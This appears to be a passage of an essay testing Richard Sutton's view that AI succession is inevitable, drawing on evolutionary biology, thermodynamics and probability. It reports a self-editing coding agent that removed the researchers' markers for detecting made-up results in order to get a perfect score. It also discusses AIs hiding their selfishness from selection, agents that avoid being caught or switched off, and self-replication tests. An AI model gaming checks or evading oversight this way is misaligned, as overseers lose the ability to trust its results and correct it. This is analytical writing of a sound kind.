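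A common rule also has to cover nearly every mind. Suppose all the minds obey a growth limit of 1.05 times a month, except for one in a million that grows by 1.10 times. The rule-breakers and their copies would make up half the population in just under 25 years. That leaves a good deal of time to catch them, but if the minds grew by the same factors every hour instead of every month, it would take about 12 days.

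This is awkward for Sutton, who prefers a world of many agents with no central authority over them. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one wants, because other people want different futures and this leads to conflict. A limit on how fast every AI may copy itself, or on which designs may exist, is a plan for everybody's future. Without such a limit, Sutton's age of design would have many designers and many designs that multiply at different rates, which is enough to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

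Agents without a ruler can still agree on a rule and police one another, a solution that would fit his preference for voluntary change. But a few agents in a million can defeat the agreement by staying outside it, so the policing must be very thorough, and the more thorough it is, the less decentralised the world looks.

Or he could accept that selection will continue. He told Patel that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents, and that "things will evolve". In that case design supplies new variants, probably much faster than mutation ever did, but it doesn't replace natural selection, because selection still influences which variants become common.

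### Selection for what?

The example doesn't explain why A has an advantage. People may like A better and ask for more of it, or A may steal computing power. Selection is a problem only if the things that make minds multiply are bad.

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that designed minds might still be subject to natural selection. He imagined a future population in which some agents spend part of their resources on things people value for their own sake, such as music, humour and love, while others put everything into survival and growth. Unless these activities help the first group grow enough to offset the resources they use, that group will grow more slowly and become a tiny minority. Bostrom also considered a bleaker possibility, in which competition favours minds without conscious experience and the world fills with sophisticated activity that nobody experiences.

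Bostrom thought that people could reliably avoid such outcomes only through what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This could be a world government or something looser, as long as it could solve major coordination problems. The reasoning is the same as for the common rule. Sutton wants future minds to be free of a central authority, but Bostrom thought that without something like one, they might lose whatever made them worth having.

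Hendrycks considers a nearer future. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens developers' safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks finds all three of Lewontin's conditions in AI. Agents will vary because companies and armies will want different ones for different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones because developers adapt earlier versions or imitate a competitor's. Some agents will spread more than others because they are cheaper, more accurate, or only appear more useful. Generations may also be extremely short, and he says that the number of generations matters, not the number of years.

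In one of his illustrations, a careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it will do better when it can break the law undetected, and other companies will copy what works. In another, one AI is easy to switch off and a second is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. Even if neither AI wants to keep running, the second is more likely to be running next year.

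Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. By that definition, it's almost a truism that selection favours selfishness, because selection favours whatever spreads. The worrying part is "at others' expense", and that needs a separate argument, because an AI can also spread by being useful to its user, which is the first trait on Hendrycks's list of those that help an AI spread.

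### Breeding or running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that much follows from this. They say that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AIs will undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes deliberate breeding, but then predicts the traits that blind selection produces in the wild.

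Their main comparison is with domestic animals, whose reproduction humans control. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and a dog that attacks people is likely to die without having puppies. This is selection by Lewontin's standard, and it produced docile animals rather than ruthless ones. They argue that AI systems are domesticated in the same sense. People decided which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other language models in the wild.

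Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AIs for how well they kill. Domestication also may not last. An animal that regains control of its own reproduction "goes feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would pose a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

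Hendrycks had anticipated part of this. He argued that developers do choose, but competition constrains their choices so tightly that the difference between artificial and natural selection matters little. A developer who removes a selfish trait may produce a less competitive agent, and another developer can build one that keeps the trait. He even said that, on this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

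That goes too far, because companies in competitive markets still select for what their customers want, and most customers don't want an AI that deceives them. The disagreement is about whether the people doing the selecting can see the traits they care about. Darwin noticed this difficulty with animals. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters," whereas nature acts on the whole machinery of life. A breeder can usually tell whether a dog bites, but developers and customers have more trouble seeing an AI's traits. In the study that Clark described, the people who gave higher marks to flattering answers were selecting for a fault without noticing it.

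A selfish AI that knew how people were choosing among AIs would also have reason to hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree, but reply that this explanation is nearly circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to produce. They say that for the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. This is a good objection to the claim that selection will create selfish AIs from nothing. It is weaker if training sometimes produces a little selfishness by accident, as it produced a boat that collected points instead of finishing the race. Selection on visible behaviour might then fail to remove that selfishness.

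### Exact copies and guarded goals

Critics of the evolutionary argument can also appeal to the accuracy of digital copying. Evolution needs variation, and random errors in copying DNA supply much of it. Boudry and Friederich report that, after repair, cells like ours generally make no more than one error per ten billion letters of DNA copied. Even that rate supplies enough variation over billions of letters and many generations. A computer, however, can check a copy against the original and correct every mistake. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian because, although they multiply at different rates, they have no source of new variants.

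Exact copying doesn't prevent the 99-month takeover, though, since every copy in that example was perfect. It does prevent further selection, because once A is the whole population there is nothing left to select. Evolution can build up complicated new traits only if new variants keep appearing. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, variation is necessary for change but "cannot be unbounded", since too much of it would destroy the gains already made. AI developers add variants all the time, and Sutton's agents would do so without any help, since he wants them to keep learning after they are copied.

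Deliberate changes do alter the process. Boudry and Friederich note that engineers can make large leaps, whereas evolution mostly proceeds in small steps, and that developers borrow ideas from one another. Borrowing lets a design inherit features from several lineages. If B's makers adopted the feature that made A multiply faster, the two designs would grow at the same rate and A would never take over. But every mind would then have that feature, so selection would have acted on the feature instead of the design, and whether that is reassuring depends on what the feature does.

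A different reply starts from the AIs' own goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems has a reason to give its successors the same goal, so it may copy itself exactly or check each new design carefully. Boudry and Friederich think that self-improving AIs might plan their own evolution in this way, which would be no more blind than breeding by humans. The reply assumes that capable AIs will care about keeping their goals, and Boudry doubts assumptions of that kind. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he objects that arguments from "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, rest on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

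If the AIs do guard their goals, the goals within each line won't drift, but one line can still outgrow another. If A and B both guard their goals perfectly, A still passes half of the total after 99 months. Guarding even helps selection, because it makes offspring more like their parents.

Foresight is more useful than guarding here. If B can do the same calculation as everyone else, it can foresee A's growth and decide to multiply by 1.10 as well, putting off the piano. Nobody has to impose a common rate, so Sutton could welcome this answer. But B has to live like A for as long as A keeps growing, so B never gets to play the piano if A never stops.

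### Selection in practice

Biologists took up the argument again in April 2026, in *Evolvable AI*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and define success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the biologists think the danger is much closer.

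The biologists also see design as a reason for more alarm. According to a release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Sutton expects designed minds to change faster for much the same reason, but he welcomes it. The biologists want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, which Sutton opposes.

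Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that he answered them with a commentary in the same journal and that they published a short reply. His commentary was titled "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat", according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on the blog prior probability. The "not yet" means that he disagrees with them largely about timing.

Engineers also use selection within the design process. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the better ones. Among other things, it found a way to speed up part of the training of Google's Gemini models. An AI therefore helped to design AI, as Sutton predicts, and it did so by variation and selection.

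The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the company Sakana AI and academic colleagues, applied the method to a coding agent that edits its own code. The researchers kept an archive of versions and let new ones branch off. During the experiment, the agent's score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate test, the researchers scored versions on how well they avoided making up results from tools they hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

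Both systems are domesticated, since people chose the tests and could stop the search whenever they liked. But the cheating version shows the weak point in the comparison with dogs. The researchers selected for a high score, which they took as a sign of honesty, but this version scored high by cheating, and they caught it because they checked.

Selection may already act on the characters that language models play, too. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay about how ideas of AI succession spread, describes two opposing pressures. Without moderation, the personas that spread are those that claim to be conscious and form emotional bonds with users, who then pass them on. Developers select against such claims because they want their products to seem harmless. The essay doesn't measure which pressure is stronger. If its description is right, a single model can host many competing personas,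 and these can vary even when the model's file is copied exactly.

An AI that could copy itself without help would escape domestication more directly. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI would need to replicate itself, such as getting access to computing power, obtaining a copy of a model and keeping the copy running. The best models did well on many of these skills but badly on some of the harder ones, and the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of replicating on its own. Later that year the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models it tested are now at least a year old, so current ones can probably do more.

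The tests measure whether an AI can copy itself under controlled conditions, not whether it is inclined to. Selection can shape AIs that lack this ability, because people already copy models in enormous numbers and choose which ones to copy. If AIs gained that ability, humans could lose control over the copying rates. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on humans keeping that control, as would any common rule.

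## Whether this counts as a stage in the history of the universe

Even if natural selection keeps working among designed minds, their arrival could still be a turning point in cosmic history. But singling out four stages in everything that has happened since the big bang requires a standard that other events don't meet. Sutton's remarks suggest two such standards. The first, from his 2015 slide, is to define an age by whatever is most prominent in it, but that depends on where the observer is. An astronomer in another galaxy would still see stars here and no sign of life or design.

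By 2025 he seemed to count a stage whenever one kind of thing gave rise to another. This criterion is too broad, because planets also gave rise to oceans, and living things gave rise to coal. It also conflicts with his placing dust before stars. Cosmic dust consists mostly of elements heavier than hydrogen and helium, which stars make, so the first stars formed from gas before there was any dust.

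### The biologists' criteria

Biologists have worked on a smaller version of this problem for thirty years. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) saw no theoretical reason to expect living things to become more complex over time. Some had done so, and the two biologists suggested that this happened through a few major transitions in how living things store and transmit information. They listed eight, from the first molecules in compartments to human societies with language. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts that they also noticed a pattern in which things that once replicated independently could later do so only as parts of something larger. Mitochondria, for example, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only inside cells.

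Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, describes other recurring features, such as division of labour and the control of conflict among the parts. He points out that nobody claimed every transition has every feature, so no set number of features qualifies something as a transition.

Designed minds meet the information criterion best, since a computer can copy what one of them has learned into the next. Szathmáry also distinguishes limited heredity, in which a lineage can pass on only a few types, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals. A tiny network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible settings, or about 10^4,816, so its heredity is unlimited. But this success is awkward for Sutton, because a mind that benefits from exact copying does so by replicating, and people were copying computer files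 exactly long before they had designed minds to copy.

Designed minds do much worse on joining. People still have children without any help from AI, and AI systems have never replicated independently, so they have no independence to give up. They need people to make the chips and run the power stations. Sutton forecasts the opposite of joining, in which something humans produced becomes independent of them. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses a biological case of this. Transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as cells in one animal's body, escaped its control and became lineages that spread from host to host. Designed minds would resemble these cancers in their origin, though not necessarily in the harm they do. Szathmáry doesn't list these cancers among the major transitions.

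AIs could still join one another. A mind that merged with its returning copies, as Sutton imagines, would be a little like cells staying together after they divide. Biologists call that kind of transition fraternal, because the members are kin. If the copies lost the ability to multiply on their own, the larger mind would meet the joining criterion.

Division of labour is easier to find, since developers already build AI systems for different jobs. But bakers and plumbers also specialise, and trade hasn't turned them into a single organism. Szathmáry also expects the parts to cooperate strongly and have very little conflict after a transition, and the larger unit to constrain how they evolve. Sutton prefers a decentralised world, which is nearly the opposite.

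*Transitions in cognitive evolution* also stresses that a transition changes what can evolve afterwards. Chromosomes may have spread simply because linked genes compete less with one another, but they then made complicated networks of genes possible. Designed minds may well open up possibilities on that scale, but so far this is a forecast. Szathmáry separately lists "limited transitions", which have the usual features but have not led to a great diversity of descendants, and he describes them as still in bud. If AI belongs in his classification at all, it would be as a limited transition for now.

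The case for counting designed minds as a transition is good on information, speculative on later evolution and very weak on joining. The case for language is similar, and critics have objected to its place on the 1995 list. According to *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, language and the genetic code changed how information travels without creating a new kind of individual, so the list mixes different sorts of event. Szathmáry disagrees about the code. He thinks it grew when cells with partly different codes merged and could no longer survive separately. If language stays on the list, there is some reason to add AI, but if the list is limited to events that created new individuals, it should include neither.

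Szathmáry himself seems willing to add such a transition to his list. In the HUN-REN release on evolvable AI, he warned of "a new 'major transition'" in which AI would replace humans or at least dominate them. This is a strange use of his own term, because neither replacement nor domination is among his criteria for a major transition.

The biologists' list gives even less support to Sutton's earlier boundaries. Nearly everything on it, including complex cells, animals and language, appeared during his single age of replicators. That age began with the first hereditary replicators, whose origin Szathmáry doesn't count as an evolutionary transition because nothing could evolve without heredity.

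### Other ways of counting

Sutton's four ages more closely resemble schemes that start with physics. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil divided history into six epochs, the first four defined by where patterns of information reside: in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. Next, in the fifth epoch, human intelligence merges with technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. Stars and planets have no epochs of their own. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* notes that Kurzweil's calculated dates are now out of date, but his criterion doesn't depend on them.

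In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign during their lives. Bacteria (Life 1.0) can redesign neither their bodies nor their behaviour. Humans (Life 2.0) can redesign their behaviour by learning a language or a trade, which Tegmark compares to installing software, but they mostly can't redesign their bodies. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign both. Tegmark suggests that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1, so the boundaries aren't sharp.

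Tegmark's scheme is the closest of these to Sutton's, since its criterion is design and its next stage is AI. But Tegmark defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, so Life 3.0 would still replicate. Müller and colleagues number the stages differently, calling evolvable AI a possible "Life 2.0", presumably because they don't give human learning its own number.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson ranks things by a single quantity, energy rate density, which is the power flowing through a thing divided by its mass. He usually gives it in ergs per second per gram, and his rounded figures are 2 for the Sun, 20,000 for a human body, 150,000 for a human brain and 500,000 for modern society. One of his units is 0.0001 watts per kilogram, so the sums are easy to redo with ordinary measurements:

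| Thing | Power (watts) | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Rank by watts per kg | Rank by total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^30 | 0.00019 | 4 | 1 |
| Human body | 130 | 70 | 1.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Human brain | 20 | 1.3 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| Human society | 1.8 × 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^11 | 51 | 1 | 2 |

Per kilogram, a person uses about 10,000 times as much energy as the Sun. Chaisson takes the rise in this figure from stars to society as a measure of growing complexity. He divides cosmic history into seven ages, from particles to culture, and expects a "Life Era" in which technological beings gain control over matter.

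Ranking by total power gives a very different order, with the Sun first and the brain last. A measure closer to the biologists' would be how much information a thing can copy into a successor. The brain would rank at the bottom with the Sun on that measure, because nobody can copy what a brain has learned. A human body would score about 775 megabytes for its genome.

The result also depends on which mass is counted. The figure for society divides the energy people use by the weight of their bodies, roughly seven billion people at 50 kg each. It leaves out the weight of the buildings, roads and machines that use most of the energy. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that human-made things weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing by that mass instead gives about 0.016 watts per kilogram, which is lower than the figure for the human body.

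Chaisson's measure is the number of watts something uses per kilogram. A computer server built for AI might use 10 kilowatts and weigh 130 kg, which gives it a score of about 77 and places it after society, as Sutton would want. But a hair dryer that uses 1,800 watts and weighs 0.6 kg scores 3,000. The measure also gives more efficient machines lower scores. If engineers built a mind equal to a human brain that weighed the same and ran on two watts, it would score 1.5, a little below a human body. So if designed minds are something new, it isn't because of how much energy they use per kilogram.

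Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, also bases its argument on energy. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, starts from Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as writing that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and turns it into more entropy. On this view, the next stage is whatever captures more free energy, and Verdon wants people to help the process along.

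The theorem he cites supports much less than this. It compares a process with the same process running backwards. In a simple form, for a process that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*,

P(forwards)/P(backwards) = e^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is 10*kT*, the process is about 22,000 times likelier to run forwards than backwards. This doesn't make it likelier than some other process that releases less heat. Suppose one process releases 10*kT* and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, while another releases 1*kT* and has a one-in-two chance. Both can obey the theorem, and the one that releases less heat is 500,000 times more likely. A fried egg won't unfry itself, but it doesn't follow that the universe wants eggs fried.

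England proposed, more cautiously, that some kinds of matter under a steady supply of energy settle into arrangements that absorb it well. To apply this to AI, Verdon would have to show that societies behave like those systems and that AI captures more energy than the alternatives. Even then, he would have shown a continuous tendency, with no point at which one stage ends and another begins. Verdon's passage also describes matter as adapting for its own "preservation and replication", so it can't support a forecast that replication will end.

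Sutton has four stages, Kurzweil six, Tegmark three and Chaisson seven. Biologists also disagree on the number. Szathmáry cut the original eight transitions to seven, dropping sex and adding a separate entry for plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in plant cells. *On the Statistical Mechanics of Life* has a longer list because it divides the history more finely, with separate entries for photosynthesis, neurons and the changes in synapses that allow memory. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) examines fifteen transitions, seven of them in human culture.

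The order of the stages is less arbitrary than their number, because some things must exist before others can. Rocky planets need elements from stars, and a designed mind needs a designer. Designed minds therefore come late in any count, but Sutton chose to place them fourth, with no comparable stage between the first replicator and the first computer.

### What happens to the older stage

Sutton's expectation that design will take over from replication requires new stages to displace old ones, and mostly they haven't. In *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, the biologist Eugene Koonin warns against taking "transition" to mean displacement, and says that simpler and more complex forms live side by side afterward. Stars kept shining after planets formed. Szathmáry accepts that the Earth is still, in a sense, a habitat dominated by bacteria and similar cells.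 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 2 billion for all animals and 0.06 billion for humans. Older units that lost their independence often survived as parts of larger ones, as mitochondria did.

At least one good example supports Sutton. Before DNA and proteins, RNA probably both stored life's information and drove its chemical reactions. DNA and proteins then took over most of that work, and no known cell now lives by RNA alone, though every cell still uses it. A new stage can also be a disaster for existing life without competing for its role. *On the Statistical Mechanics of Life* notes that photosynthesis led to a mass extinction by filling the air with oxygen.

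Bacteria have lasted partly because animals never took up most of what bacteria do. Engineers are building designed minds to do what humans do best, so the survival of bacteria is weak evidence that humans will keep their place. But that survival is a good reason not to infer that an old stage ends when a new one begins. Sutton would need a separate argument that designed minds will compete with humans and win.

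### Merger instead of succession

If major transitions usually join older units together, AI's part in the next one might be to join with humans. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas has argued for something like this. According to Rifat, at the 2023 session in Toronto he agreed with Sutton's ecological view of technology but objected to treating intelligence as a matter of dominance. He said that people who fear smarter beings will exterminate less smart ones forget that there are "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he presents life's great advances as symbioses and argues that humans and their technology already form one.

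The historical record is less comforting than he suggests. People reached New Zealand about 700 years ago, and the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within roughly two centuries. The settlers were hunting for food, not trying to exterminate the birds. Species can also depend on each other without merging. People and wheat have done so for thousands of years and still reproduce separately.

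The biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* whether that last step could happen with AI. Their main precedent, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), is the origin of complex cells, when two independent microbes became one organism. Natural selection could act on pairs of humans and AIs only if the pairs themselves met Lewontin's conditions. Rainey (2023) suggests a simple way to meet them in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Society could require everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device could start with algorithms copied from the parents' devices.

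Rainey uses an experiment on bacteria to illustrate how an outside rule can create a new unit of selection. The experimenters filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red-glowing and green-glowing cells, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest wells, both colours survived. The experimenters' rule made each mixed community reproduce as a unit, even though the cells had no tendency to cooperate.

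Nothing like this rule exists for people and AI. In his 2026 paper, Rainey says that today's language models broadly fit a type of AI that persists and improves without having offspring. Huge numbers of people share the same few models and can switch at any time, so there are few lasting differences between person-AI pairs for a child to inherit. Frequent updates would also make inheritance difficult. If developers replaced their models every six months, a device that a 25-year-old parent had received at birth would be 50 versions out of date.

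Rainey proposes a faster route, through companies. If a firm's routines, training methods and decisions were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system, hire new people and have a second firm much like the first. Competition could then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and Rainey expects these firms to select and keep workers who comply with the AI's routines. This avoids the slowness of human generations, but it makes the humans replaceable staff rather than half of a reproducing pair.

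An evolutionary individual also needn't be a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) argues that a human–AI composite would need further organisation to count as a cognitive individual.

Sutton could accept a merger as one form of succession, since he counts augmented humans among the successors. But a composite that natural selection could act on would have to reproduce, so replication wouldn't have ended.

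A merger would not keep humans in charge either. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey thinks that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

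## Sutton's four-step argument that succession is inevitable

Rainey thinks that humans could end up as a subordinate part of something larger. Sutton's prediction is firmer, since he thinks that humans as they are now will certainly lose first place. The argument he gave Patel in September 2025 has four premises:

1. No government or other organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
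2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that "you're going to have succession to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans." He called this "sort of inevitable" but added that the outcome could still be good or bad. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion. He disputed only whether people should feel comfortable about it, and pointed out that the Nazis were human too.

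The conclusion Patel agreed to doesn't quite follow. A small country that doubles its army gains power but may still be weaker than a large one. Bales similarly argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AI systems soon seized vast amounts of power, someone would still have to show that humans would lose theirs. Sutton therefore needs a stronger fourth premise, that the most intelligent things will end up with more power than humans have.

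The phrase "AI-enabled, augmented humans" makes the conclusion easier to satisfy. A person with a brain implant would presumably count, and perhaps so would a dictator with an obedient superintelligence. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns of a similar case, in which a few people control an AI that is powerful enough to dominate humanity and does what they want. Counting this as succession makes Sutton's prediction more likely to come true, but the prediction then includes a future in which ordinary humans use AI to rule other humans. If such cases don't count, Sutton is making a stronger claim that needs more support.

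### Four senses of "inevitable"

Sutton's argument can't establish that succession will happen whatever anyone does, in the way that the Sun will run out of hydrogen, because its first premise is about how people organise themselves. If the lack of a common authority is part of the reason to expect succession, a common authority might prevent it.

An event can also be certain given enough time, as a die will eventually land on six if somebody keeps throwing it. Sutton's "eventually" and "over time" suggest he means this. If the chance of succession were 1% every year, it would be about 63% likely within a century and over 99% likely within five centuries. But this reasoning fails if the chance falls too quickly. If it were 10% in the first decade and halved in each decade after that, the total would never exceed about 19%.

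A disaster could also permanently prevent succession before it happens. If each decade brings a 10% chance of succession and a 1% chance of such a disaster, the probability that succession comes first is 10/11, or about 91%. Sutton gave human-level AI a similar probability, 90%, in 2015, when he still mentioned that humanity might destroy itself.

Other events are certain unless people coordinate. At a concert, everyone may prefer to sit, but once the front rows stand, the people behind them have to stand to see. This sense of "inevitable" fits premise one best. A company or country may dislike where AI is going and still carry on, because its rivals will carry on without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites a general version of this argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He holds that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes,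 even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while.

Often, though, people say "inevitable" when they just mean "very likely".

Sutton's premises best support a mixture of these senses, in which succession will happen given enough time unless people coordinate to prevent it or something else stops the research. His first premise is that no common authority exists now, but his argument requires that none emerge before succession, which by his own timetable may be decades away.

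Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes strong technological determinism, in which technology develops by its own logic and determines social change, from a weaker kind, in which technology and society influence each other but technology has the larger role. Sutton's argument is at most the weaker kind, because it appeals to a political fact. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Sutton could reply that, without a common authority, someone will always decide to go through.

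He seems to have accepted something like the weaker view in 2023. One point of agreement that Rifat lists from the Toronto session is that technology often seems to follow an inevitable path, but history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can have real consequences.

### Four steps at 90% each

If each of the four premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach 90% overall, each premise would need a chance of about 97.4%, and to reach 99%, about 99.75%.

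The premises aren't independent, and most of the connections between them raise the combined probability. If nobody can stop the research, it is more likely to succeed. If researchers find out how intelligence works, they remove one of the main obstacles to superintelligence. Someone who takes this into account might give premise one 90%, premise two 95% if premise one is true, premise three 98% if both of those are true, and premise four 90% if all the others are. The product is about 75%.

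However, progress towards premise three could help make premise one false by leading to a single authority. A government that reached superintelligence first might use it to impose one, or other governments might see this coming and form a common authority to prevent it.

If each of the four premises has an overall 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is between 60% and 90%, however they are connected. It is 60% if no two ever fail together, because the four 10% risks then add up to 40%, and 90% if they always fail together. Correlation can therefore raise the chance above the 66% that applies if the premises are independent, but it can't make the conclusion certain.

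The chance of succession itself could be higher, since it might happen in another way. A world government might choose it, or gene editing might produce augmented humans before anyone understood intelligence. The chance could also be lower, because the most intelligent beings might gain some power without overtaking humans.

### Reaching superintelligence

Recent progress in AI supports premise three better than premise two. Patel reminded Sutton in their interview that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved since. Developers achieved this mostly by training larger systems in better ways, without first working out how intelligence works.

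Sutton's second premise is stronger than his argument needs. A superintelligence that people built without understanding it might still take over from them. A premise about building superintelligence would be more plausible than one about understanding it, but the successors might then not be designed in Sutton's sense.

Human ability isn't an obvious place for progress to stop, either. AlphaGo was already better than any human Go player, and Patel pointed out that AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so these results are weaker evidence about an AI that has to run a business or win an election.

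Experts disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive. In July 2026 Sutton's median estimate was still 2040. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. For a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116.

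The survey is old for this field, and the gap between those two dates shows how much the answers depend on wording. Grace and colleagues also told the researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes much of what premise one is about.

Whether the date is 2040 or 2116 matters little to a claim about what will happen eventually, but it matters more to premise one, because a later date gives governments longer to coordinate.

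### Does power follow intelligence?

Sutton's definition of intelligence gives premise four only some support. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, more of it should help an agent get what it wants, and money and energy are useful for almost any goal. But achieving goals takes more than computation. A chess grandmaster in a prison cell may be much cleverer than the guard and still be unable to get out, because the guard has the keys.

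The agent's goals needn't be its own, either. A reader commenting under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Richard Sutton* makes this objection to Sutton's definition and adds that an "intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Such a servant could gain resources for its employer without having any power itself, much as accountants handle far more money than they own. The Shanghai Municipal Government reports that Sutton said in Shanghai that power flows to the most intelligent "agents", whereas he said "things" to Patel. This matters because a very intelligent thing might be only a tool.

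Intelligence helps people gain power, but only to a limited extent. In a 2018 study of Swedish men, Renée Adams and colleagues found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. About one man in six scored higher than that, and hardly any of them ran a large company. The most intelligent people often work for somebody else, as in the case of the physicists who built the atomic bomb but didn't get to decide how to use it.

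David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that John von Neumann "somehow didn't take over the Earth", but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He thinks people have been able to let others become more powerful partly because humans are all roughly similar in intelligence, and AI could change that. If he is right, we can't learn much about a far larger gap in intelligence by comparing people with each other.

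States provide little support for premise four, because their power depends heavily on size, wealth and organisation. In the thirteenth century the Mongols conquered China, which had far more people and some of the world's most advanced technology. The Mongols' advantages included cavalry and military organisation, and there is no reason to think they were more intelligent.

The best evidence for Sutton comes from comparing species. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans of the same weight, but humans decide how much forest chimpanzees get. Whether humans gained this position through individual intelligence is less clear. Patel described an example from Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how people pass on skills. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so people copy their elders, whose method developed over generations.

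Sutton accepted this account but called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Although it may be small, a very clever person without it would soon go hungry in the Arctic. Humans' power over other species seems to come at least as much from shared knowledge as from what each person can figure out alone. This counts against premise four as Sutton states it, but it doesn't favor humans, because AIs that can copy what they have learned could share knowledge much faster than humans can.

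### Have smarter beings exterminated less smart ones?

Agüera y Arcas's claim that this has hardly ever happened is wrong for animals. Counterexamples include the moa and Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee that was extinct 27 years after Europeans discovered it in 1741.

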